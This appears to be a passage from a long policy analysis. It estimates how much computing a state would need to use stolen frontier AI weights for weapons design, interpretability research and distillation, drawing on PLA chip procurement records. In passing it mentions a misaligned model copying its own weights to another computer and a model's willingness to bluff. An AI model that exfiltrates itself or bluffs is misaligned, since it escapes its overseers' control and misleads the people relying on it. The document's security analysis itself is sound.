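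A state probably wouldn't have to steal a model to do the same, either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by a year or less. If so, by late 2026 a state could have downloaded a model about as good as o3 and run it on its own closed network. Stealing a newer model would be worthwhile only if it did the job much better.

### Fifty experts and their agents

Suppose a state gives a stolen model to 50 weapons experts, and each of them uses a million tokens a day. At 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, each expert can ask 50 questions a day, or about one every ten minutes. Few people would want to ask much more than that, because even 300-word answers would give them 15,000 words a day to read.

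The whole team uses 50 million tokens a day. If the model writes all of them, which is the most demanding assumption, one server would need about three hours at V4-Pro's speed, or 15 hours in the middle case. In that case, a second server would let the experts get all their answers during the working day.

Agents use far more tokens. Suppose each expert's agents use 100 million tokens a day, the limit AISI set for one attempt at its simulated company network. The number of servers needed depends heavily on how many of those tokens are old text that the agents reread. The table shows how many servers 50 experts would need if the servers ran day and night.

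| Tokens per expert per day | V4-Pro's speed | Middle case | No profit in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, all written by the model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 100 million, mostly reread (as in the Bun project) | 0.6 | 6 | 28 |
| 100 million, all written by the model | 12 | 62 | 650 |

A small fleet is enough for ordinary questions in all three cases. It is also enough for agents in the middle case, if they reread as much as the agents in the Bun software project did. It is far too small if the model writes 100 million new tokens a day for every expert, but that is 75 million words each, which only software could check.

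For most researchers in 2026, 100 million tokens a day is probably a generous estimate. As part of its support for the Genesis Mission, OpenAI is giving about 2,000 researchers a total of $4 million in access to Codex, its programming agent, or $2,000 each. At GPT-6 Astra's prices and with Bun's mix of tokens, $2,000 buys about 940 million tokens, which would last nine days at 100 million a day. OpenAI presumably expects the money to last longer than that.

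A state that gave the model to a whole laboratory would need many more chips. If 5,000 scientists used agents as heavily as the 50 experts, they would need about 630 servers in the middle case, twice as many as Venado has. Los Alamos also seems to want more computing power. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects, and the laboratory planned to open two new AI supercomputers in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research.

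A shortage of chips could therefore limit a state that wanted everyone in its weapons programme to use the model. But a state that had stolen the weights would probably want to keep the theft secret, so it might not let 5,000 people use the model even if it had enough chips.

### Simulation needs its own computers

A language model can suggest a design and explain its reasons, but engineers need physics software to calculate how the design will behave. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). It describes simulation tools as necessary for precision and its models as helping with conceptual work, such as connecting ideas across fields and testing hypotheses.

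El Capitan, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supercomputer that is among the world's fastest, did all the modelling of heat flow and vibration for Aires Tide. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists expertise in modelling and simulation among the laboratory's contributions. A thief with ten servers and no supercomputer could have the same conversations with a model as Turner's engineers, but couldn't run the calculations that made those conversations useful.

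Suppose an agent uses a million tokens, again with Bun's mix, to prepare one simulation and review the result. In the middle case, one server could do this about 800 times a day. If the laboratory's supercomputer has time for only 100 simulations a day, that server is idle for most of the day. A second supercomputer would double the number of designs the team could try, but a second server wouldn't increase it.

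A shortage of chips can limit simulation too, because many supercomputers now use the same kinds of chips as AI. Venado, for instance, runs both simulations and AI models. But a weapons programme would face this shortage whether or not it had stolen a model. States that already have nuclear weapons also have some computers for simulating them, and China's nuclear weapons laboratory has managed to buy American chips.

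Designers can also use simulation to catch a model's mistakes. After *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quoted the Vox article on the forum LessWrong, one reader worried about o3's willingness to bluff and hoped the laboratories had used it only for tasks they could verify. An engineer can check a proposed part in a simulation within a day or so. But a wrong answer about how a material will age could go unnoticed for years, and running more copies of the model would not expose it any sooner.

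### Test data, materials and factories

Williams argues that nobody can simply tell an AI model to design a nuclear weapon and expect anything useful. His reasons include the licence, the guardrails specially configured for national security work, and the closed network that keeps the output inside the US government. A state with stolen weights could ignore the licence, remove the guardrails and use its own closed network, but it would still need the laboratories' other resources, starting with their data.

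The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, Vox reports. OpenAI's models were not trained on the secret records of those tests. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says that commercial models "often fall short" on the laboratories' own questions because the companies have no access to such data. He leads a project in which the three laboratories trained a shared prototype. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, and they then averaged the copies' weights without exchanging the data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*.

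A foreign weapons programme has its own records, though possibly from far fewer tests. The simplest way to use them is to give the model the relevant documents with each question, which takes little computing, as it does for a file on a military target. Training the model further on the secret data might work better but takes more chips. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA's simulation office, says his agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified data. If he is right, the number of chips could limit even a team of 50.

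Training can't give a model a measurement that nobody has made. OpenAI is planning a research project, the "Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", to separate the scientific problems that AI can help solve with existing knowledge from those that still require physical evidence. Weapons design surely includes both kinds, but outsiders can't tell in what proportion.

Materials and manufacturing take even longer to acquire. Vox points out that most of the Manhattan Project was industrial work to produce uranium and plutonium in Tennessee and Washington State, rather than physics at Los Alamos. Los Alamos now makes plutonium cores again, as part of a modernisation programme that will cost $1.7 trillion. Manufacturing was difficult even for Aires Tide. The laboratories' industrial partners couldn't print the body at the required size and speed, so the laboratories used their own manufacturing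 centre.

Testing adds further delays. The laboratories finished the Aires Tide design work and first versions by March 2026, but the two successful flight tests took place in May. The tests used smaller versions of the vehicle, and the team recovered only one of the two.

These other stages limit how much time faster design can save. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, including two years of design work that a model can help with. If ten servers make that work ten times as fast, the programme takes 8.2 years. If a thousand servers make it a hundred times as fast, the programme takes 8.02 years. The first ten servers save nearly two years, and the other 990 save about two more months. The numbers are invented, but extra servers will add little whenever materials, manufacturing and testing take up most of the time.

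Such savings may still matter a great deal. A state that gets a new weapon two years early could change a rival's plans, and a few servers might be enough to make that possible. Williams wants new weapons in time to influence adversaries' decisions.

### How much models help novices and experts

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model adds to what its user could already do. The two most relevant findings from 2026 come from biology and chemistry rather than nuclear weapons, and they concern very different users.

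In one randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in biology. Four of those who could use mid-2025 AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the others (6.6%). The models clearly did not turn most of the novices into competent laboratory workers. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a fairly large effect, perhaps even a doubling of the completion rate.

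The other is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards, which is how a thief would use it. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings don't establish that models help experts more than novices. The models were about a year apart, and Anthropic was judging its own product rather than reporting a trial with two groups of users. The claim may well be true, because experts can act on good advice and recognise bad advice, whereas novices may fail at the practical work whatever advice they get.

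Neither finding measures what a state weapons team would gain. The novices lacked practical skills that such a team has had for decades, so we can infer almost nothing about the team from their failures. Anthropic's "well-resourced actors" are much closer, but a threshold for novel weapons leaves out a lot of what a state might want. A country with an existing arsenal may mainly want to maintain it more cheaply, or to finish in three years a design that would otherwise take its staff five. A model could be very valuable for either purpose without making a new kind of weapon possible.

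A state team would also combine the model with secret test data and its own simulation software, which could make the model much more useful than it is in public tests. But an experienced team may already know most of what the model could tell it. There is no public evidence about which effect is larger.

The US laboratories are well placed to measure how much the model helps experts. They could give comparable teams the same design problem, provide the model to only some of them, vary the number of tokens each team may use, and compare how long the teams take. Varying the tokens would show whether a team with a hundred servers does any better than a team with ten. The laboratories would probably classify the results.

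## Studying the stolen model and training others on its output

A state with its own AI developers may be as interested in the stolen model itself as in the work it can do. Its researchers could learn how the victim designed the model, examine its internal workings, or test it to predict how the victim's own systems will behave. They could also train another model on its answers, the only one of these uses that takes much computing.

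Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, lists the motives an attacker might have. A thief could remove the safeguards and misuse the model, sell it to other governments, or get early use of a model that the developer hasn't released. Activists might publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model might copy its own weights to another computer. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering the model to the public, because the developer could run it more cheaply. He also doubts that a thief would learn much about building AI.

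### What the weights reveal

His reason is that the weights show the model's architecture "but not much else". The file contains many tables of numbers, and an engineer can work out from their sizes how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts each contains, without running the model. One of Banerjee's readers adds that how easy this is depends partly on the file's format, since a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file that also describes the program.

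The weights don't directly show what text the developer trained on, how it filtered that text, how it rewarded good answers or which experiments failed. Banerjee allows one exception. If the developer trained the model on internal company documents, or the model kept learning while in use inside the company, a thief might get some of the trade secrets by asking the model. But Banerjee doubts that developers put such secrets in their training data. The exception seems more plausible for a model meant only for the developer's own researchers than for one on sale.

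RAND has since treated this know-how as a separate target. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a thief can't copy it as one file. They note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, slightly more than Banerjee concedes. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

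A thief can use stolen weights at once, while stolen know-how helps with every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rival that had learned this method before it was published could have used it to improve each of its later models, though it would have gained no new model to run.

Know-how is worth most to a state that already has many chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. A developer with 50,000 chips who learned a rival's methods a year early could train as if it had 150,000. A thief with 80 chips could train as if it had 240, still far too few to train a leading model.

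### Looking inside the model

Researchers study a model's internal workings by recording the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes text and looking for patterns that correspond to particular ideas or decisions. They need the weights for this, because an online service normally returns only the answer.

Suppose the researchers record the numbers each layer produces as the model processes 100 million tokens. One server could do this in a little over three hours at V4-Pro's speed, or 16 hours in the middle case. If the model has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, the recordings fill 84 terabytes. The researchers would probably spend months studying them. Some methods also train extra networks to sort the recordings, which takes more computing.

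It is less clear what a state would gain. Its researchers can already practise these methods on open-weight models, so the theft would give them only a better model to study. They might learn why it is better, but they would still have to work out how to train one like it.

### Predicting the victim's systems

A copy of the model could also help a state predict how its rival's systems will behave. If an American agency uses the same model to sort intelligence reports, an adversary can run its own examples through the copy and learn what the model tends to overlook. Testing 100,000 cases with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each would take ten servers half a day at V4-Pro's speed, or two and a half days in the middle case. If the model is on sale, the state could do some of this testing through the developer's service, but the developer might notice.

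The results would apply only partly to the real system, which has its own instructions, tools and human reviewers. They could also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, and after that, someone studying a stolen copy of Claude would have learned little about how Maven behaved.

### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the best-documented of these aims because several Chinese laboratories have allegedly done it through Anthropic's service, without stealing any weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

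By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories and counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. Either the traffic grew very fast that summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

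The laboratories have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its article. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which was also accused, did not reply to a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not responded when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

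In its first statement on the matter, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers complained in July that the US government had shown no evidence for its claim that Moonshot distilled American models to make Kimi K3. Since then, Anthropic has published its figures, and three US security agencies have named six Chinese firms, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports.

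OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, but the timing makes it weak evidence about K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July and describes a surge of up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, after K3's release.

### From exchanges to server-days

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses that range and assumes the model generates all the tokens. At V4-Pro's speed, one server generates about 400 million tokens a day.

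For comparison, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports using about 800,000 samples prepared with R1 to train smaller open-weight models to reason. The table uses the same length for those samples as for the exchanges.

| Data | Exchanges or samples | Tokens | Server-days at V4-Pro's speed | Server-days in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 samples | 800,000 | 8–20 billion | 20–50 | 100–250 |
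| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 120–300 billion | 300–750 | 1,500–3,750 |
| Three laboratories, reported in February | 16 million | 160–400 billion | 400–990 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 570–1,400 | 2,900–7,100 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 3,700–9,400 | 19,000–47,000 |

A small fleet could generate as much text as the R1 samples in two to five days at V4-Pro's speed, or in less than a month in the middle case. Matching the volume of the exchanges reported in February would take 40 to 99 days at that speed, or up to 16 months in the middle case. Matching Alibaba's exchanges would take at least a year and possibly 13 years.

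These estimates are probably too high for the campaigns, because many of them targeted agents' work, which involves a lot of rereading. Many exchanges also didn't produce new training samples. For example, Anthropic reports that in one ten-day period Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, used most of its three million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. The estimate for the R1 samples may instead be too low, because a developer normally discards bad answers. If it kept only one answer in four, the small fleet would need 40 to 100 days in the middle case.

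A thief may need far fewer exchanges than Alibaba's 151 million. Anthropic found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can improve a model significantly, though it doesn't say how many fewer. Interconnects compares the February campaigns with Olmo 3, an American open model whose developers used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training. Its author, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks ten times as much would have been very reasonable. In the middle case, a small fleet could write 20 billion tokens in 25 days and 200 billion in about eight months. So a patient thief could produce a useful data set on ten servers, but a laboratory in a commercial race might not be willing to wait.

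Interconnects says that more data from a stronger model doesn't always help and sometimes makes the student worse, and that finding out what works is a research problem. It says DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges probably had a negligible effect, and it does not treat distillation as crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities.

### What a thief has that a customer lacks

The laboratories that distilled Claude through Anthropic's service also used Anthropic's chips. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Answering them would have taken 74 to 186 servers at V4-Pro's speed, and 370 to 930 in the middle case. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and considers access to a banned service far easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled chips. A thief with the weights must supply all the computing itself, so stealing them doesn't get around a chip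 shortage as distilling through the service does.

However, the developer can't cut off the thief's access. Anthropic's early results suggest that its new safeguards leave distillers with 90–99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That would have reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. In the same three months, ten servers running the stolen model could generate 3 to 7 million exchanges in the middle case, or 15 to 37 million at V4-Pro's speed. If the safeguards work as well as Anthropic claims, those ten servers could produce roughly as much data as the largest known distillation campaign would now collect.

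The data could also be better. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, while a thief could read all of it. The thief could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. This allows distillation in its original technical sense, which means training a student model to match those probabilities. Interconnects says a developer can't do this through an online service, because the service doesn't return the necessary information.

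Running the model privately also protects the thief's own secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot had quietly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance video of a single person from hundreds of cameras. The customer presumably expected a Chinese model to analyse it, but the request went to an American company.

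### Training the other model

The thief might train a weaker "student" model on the stolen model's output to save chips. In the middle case, a student that needs as little compute to run as V4-Pro would do five times as much work as the stolen model on the same servers. A state could also release the student publicly. It could hardly release the stolen model, because the developer could easily recognise it, as Banerjee notes.

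A small fleet can fine-tune a fairly small student model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a student with 70 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data needs 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. Eighty H800 chips could do this in about three days if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. The weaker H20s would take about three weeks.

A larger student may not fit in the chips' memory. Training all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would need about 10.7 terabytes, but eighty H800s have only 6.4. The thief could use methods that adjust only a small part of the student, though it might learn less.

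If the thief has no suitable open-weight model, it must train one from scratch, which is far beyond a small fleet's capacity. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 2.8 million chip-hours, or four years of work for eighty chips. DeepSeek says it had 2,048 H800s, which would need 57 days. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm the number of chips but calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on them. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

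Distillation can't replace all of this computing. The best models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its trainers reward the successful attempts. Most of the computing for this goes into generating the attempts, and Interconnects explains that the student has to generate them itself. A thief could give the student a good start with a few months of the stolen model's answers, but would then need many more chips to train the student to match the stolen model.

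### Automating AI research

Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He suggests that if an internal model makes its developer's research five times as fast, a thief could use it to speed up its own research by the same factor. But the developer's gain depends on how many copies it can run. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its main internal platform. A small fleet can run nearly 600 sessions at V4-Pro's speed, so a thief would need about 500 servers to run 30,000 agents, or 2,500 servers in the middle case. Some of Anthropic's agents were probably not doing AI research, but running even a tenth as many would take about 50 servers at V4-Pro's speed.

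The agents' experiments need chips too. If each of the small fleet's 600 agents used one server for an hour a day to test its ideas, the experiments alone would take 25 servers. Interconnects reports that Olmo 3's developers used millions of chip-hours just to prepare training data. One million chip-hours would occupy 80 chips for 17 months.

Ten servers would still be enough for a few dozen AI researchers to discuss their ideas with the model, as weapons designers might, but testing those ideas would take many more chips.

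## Small lots of chips and open-weight models in the Chinese military

A stolen model is useless to a military that can't get the servers to run it, and adds little if the military already has a free model that is nearly as good. China is the best-documented case on both points. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase requests, including requests for American chips that US export controls are meant to stop it from getting.

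### Purchases and requests

The largest study of these records is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The US barred A100 sales to China in October 2022 and extended the ban to the A800 a year later, but PLA units kept requesting restricted chips.

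The buyers came from nearly every branch of the military and included units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In January 2024, a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and specified that they must run password-cracking software. Military units therefore do not always seek AI chips to run language models.

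Other studies found mostly small lots. In 2022, CSET examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, about four per contract, nearly all designed by American companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so the researchers think many were experiments.

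In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to use with two open-weight models. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* mentions three requests, each for at least eight H20s, to run the full version of DeepSeek's R1.

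Universities that work for the defence industry also buy in small numbers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* found purchases of one to six chips in 26 records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s in October. It also rented servers with eight H200s each to train AI models.

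In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, had also bought advanced American chips, at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The US had restricted sales to the laboratory since 1997. It bought mostly from resellers in China, and the chips included ordinary Intel processors as well as Nvidia's.

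### Whether the chips arrived

As The New York Times points out, the records in WireScreen's study show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but not the deliveries themselves. The study's title, which says that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, is therefore too strong, as is the statement by its author, John Costello, to the Times that the data showed this "directly and irrefutably". Some tenders clearly failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a major military research centre, had to reissue several after the US tightened its controls.

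But an award is better evidence than a request. According to Reuters, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. Suppliers won such contracts repeatedly over several years, so it would be surprising if they had delivered none of the chips.

The records are also incomplete. C4ADS (2026) says its count almost certainly understates the true number, since it covers about six months and includes only chips the documents explicitly mention. Probasco and her colleagues had no access to classified requests. A unit that planned to run a stolen American model would be especially unlikely to advertise for the hardware, so the published lots don't show how many chips the most secretive buyers have.

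### The lots compared with a small fleet

Most of the recorded lots have far fewer than the eighty chips in a small fleet. A lot's total memory determines which models it can hold. DeepSeek's R1 takes 671 gigabytes, and a stolen model with five trillion parameters would take 2,500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The table assumes the larger-memory version of the A100, the 96-gigabyte version of the H20 and eight chips in each of the cyber unit's servers.

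| Lot | Chips | Memory | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase | 2 H200s | 282 GB | Neither model |
| Each request for hardware to run R1 | 8 H20s | 768 GB | R1 |
| The PLA laboratory's request | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | R1 |
| The cyber unit's request | 32 A100s | 2,560 GB | The larger model, with almost no room for sessions |
| A small fleet | 80 H200s | 11,280 GB | Three copies of the larger model |

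Many of the documented lots can therefore run an open-weight model but not a very large stolen one. The 56 chips that C4ADS documented would be enough for the stolen model if they were in one place, but several institutions bought them for separate projects.

The small lots may reflect what the buyers needed more than what they could get. Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan for its two H200s, or about $61,500 each. At that price, eighty would cost $4.9 million, which is not much for a military programme. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology awarded a single contract worth $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers, according to WireScreen. That comes to about 835,000 yuan per server, enough for eight A100s at the prices in Reuters' records. If every server had eight, the cluster would contain about 3,800 chips, enough for 47 small fleets of eighty. Some of the servers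 may have had no AI chips, but it seems unlikely that the cluster had fewer than eighty in total.

Renting is even cheaper. Northwestern Polytechnical's seven-month contracts were for about 441,000 yuan each, or 11 yuan per chip-hour if each covered one server. Another contract in Reuters' review listed H800s at 10 yuan. At these rates, eighty chips would cost about $1 million a year. WireScreen also found that the PLA's logistics force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for computing time from a commercial provider. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for eighty chips for nearly three years.

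A thief would have good reason not to rent chips, because the data centre's staff might notice the stolen model or copy it. This risk is smaller if the data centre is in China and its operator obeys the military. Running stolen weights in Malaysia or Thailand would be riskier, though Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips there for ordinary work.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia objects to the idea that the Chinese military depends on its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. In a similar statement to The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the company dismissed the purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

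The first reply applies to training a leading model or serving very many customers, but not to running a few copies. DeepSeek's whole public service in February 2025 used about 2,200 chips at its peak. The second reply is hard to reconcile with the 474-server contract, unless the supplier never delivered or most of those servers had no AI chips.

Rizzo's other argument, that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications "with millions to spare", is more convincing. Nvidia benefits from saying this because it wants permission to sell more chips to China, but if it is true, the controls can't prevent the PLA from running a small fleet. The PLA could still have a use for Nvidia's chips. Engineers know Nvidia's software well, and The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering.

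### Smuggled chips and Huawei's output

The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 American-designed chips into China in 2024, The Wire China reports. A small fleet would need one in every 1,750 of them. Smuggling estimates are unavoidably rough, but even if this one is ten times too high, the fleet would need only one smuggled chip in 175.

Criminal cases also suggest a large trade. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia says its forecast for $200 billion CPU market includes China* (2026). That sum would buy about 500 small fleets at Northwestern Polytechnical's price. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, says billions of dollars'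 worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China and that military AI research organisations got some of them. It also reports Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them.

China also has chips that Nvidia sold before the US restricted them. At a Senate hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that the company had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to military companies (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren is a strong critic of the company, but even a much smaller number would be enough for someone who needs eighty chips.

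Huawei alone could supply a small fleet without smuggling. If it makes 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, as Bresnick reported, eighty chips are less than an hour's output. SemiAnalysis expects the company to make "millions" of chips that year, according to the New York Times, possibly because it counts more types. Some Huawei processors have only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a large stolen model might need more than eighty of them to serve many sessions. Even 160 would be less than two hours' output. The military would have to compete with Chinese AI companies for these chips, but it could probably get priority for such a small order.

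The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds AI hardware mainly around Huawei chips and appears to have won contracts worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and defence firms. At Northwestern Polytechnical's price, eighty H200s would cost 35 million yuan, so those contracts are roughly the right size for a small fleet. Reuters separately found demand for Huawei chips and use of them by PLA affiliates, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown cited (Taipei Times (2025)).

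So the controls probably can't stop the Chinese military from getting eighty chips, but they do cause delays and extra expense. Costello told the New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt to the controls. A state that stole a model without having chips ready could lose much of the model's useful life in that time, though a state that planned the theft would presumably get the chips first.

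### DeepSeek on military servers

A military with a small number of chips can use them to run open-weight models without waiting for a stolen one. In the six months before October 2025, dozens of PLA procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. These are a tiny share of all notices on the procurement site, which publishes roughly 25,000 a day, but those notices cover everything the military buys.

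McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests from units. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. A third asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other models and whose functions included "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick also cite a request for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

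The requests show what the units wanted to try, but not whether it worked. Probasco and her colleagues state that their documents don't show which systems the military adopted. In the defence industry, a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. He praised its potential for aeronautical research, but we can't tell from a public statement like this how much it helped.

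Chinese military researchers disagree about whether to use the models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and aircraft design institutes favour them, partly because they can run on less advanced Chinese chips. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more cautious. They say R1 is too large for small drones and vehicles, and that V3, which they call more compact, sometimes produces dangerous tactical suggestions such as overly aggressive target assignments. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so either the paper or Jamestown's summary must be wrong about the versions. Defence institutes that evaluated the models also complained of small test samples, which makes the favourable results less persuasive too.

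One server is enough for much of this work. In the H20 vendor's test described earlier, a server with eight chips ran a DeepSeek model of the same size as R1 at 865 tokens a second. At 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, it could answer about 3,700 questions a day, or 37 for each person in an office of a hundred.

The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, although the much stronger R1 had been free for about four months and would have fitted in the chips' memory. It may have chosen the smaller models because it could train them. Training all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and the sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. If the laboratory wanted a model it could adapt to its own data on its own machines, a huge stolen model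 would not have been a good substitute.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A military can run open-weight models privately, so no foreign company sees what it asks, and it can remove their safeguards. A stolen frontier model offers the same two advantages, so it mainly adds greater ability. How much it adds depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models. A thief who keeps using the same stolen weights would therefore lose their advantage over open-weight models after about four months.

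Ord's rule of thumb can be used to estimate how many extra servers would make up for this lead. Suppose, as a guess, that the effective amount of training in the best models grows tenfold each year, counting both extra computing and better methods. A four-month lead then means about 2.2 times as much effective training, and the free model could make up for it with three times as much inference. The table prices the extra servers at Northwestern Polytechnical's $61,500 per chip.

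| Lead of the stolen model | Inference the free model needs | Servers needed to match ten | Price of the extra servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 times as much | 30 | $10 million |
| 7 months | 7 times as much | 68 | $29 million |
| 12 months | 27 times as much | 268 | $127 million |

A state might well find it easier to buy twenty more servers than to break into OpenAI, and it may not even need the extra servers. The table assumes that the two models need equal computing per token, but the middle case used earlier assumes that a stolen model needs five times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In that case, a free model that needs as little computing per token as V4-Pro could use five times as many tokens as the stolen model on the same ten servers. With a four-month lag, the free model needs only three times as many tokens to match the stolen one, so the ten servers would do slightly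 better work with the free model.

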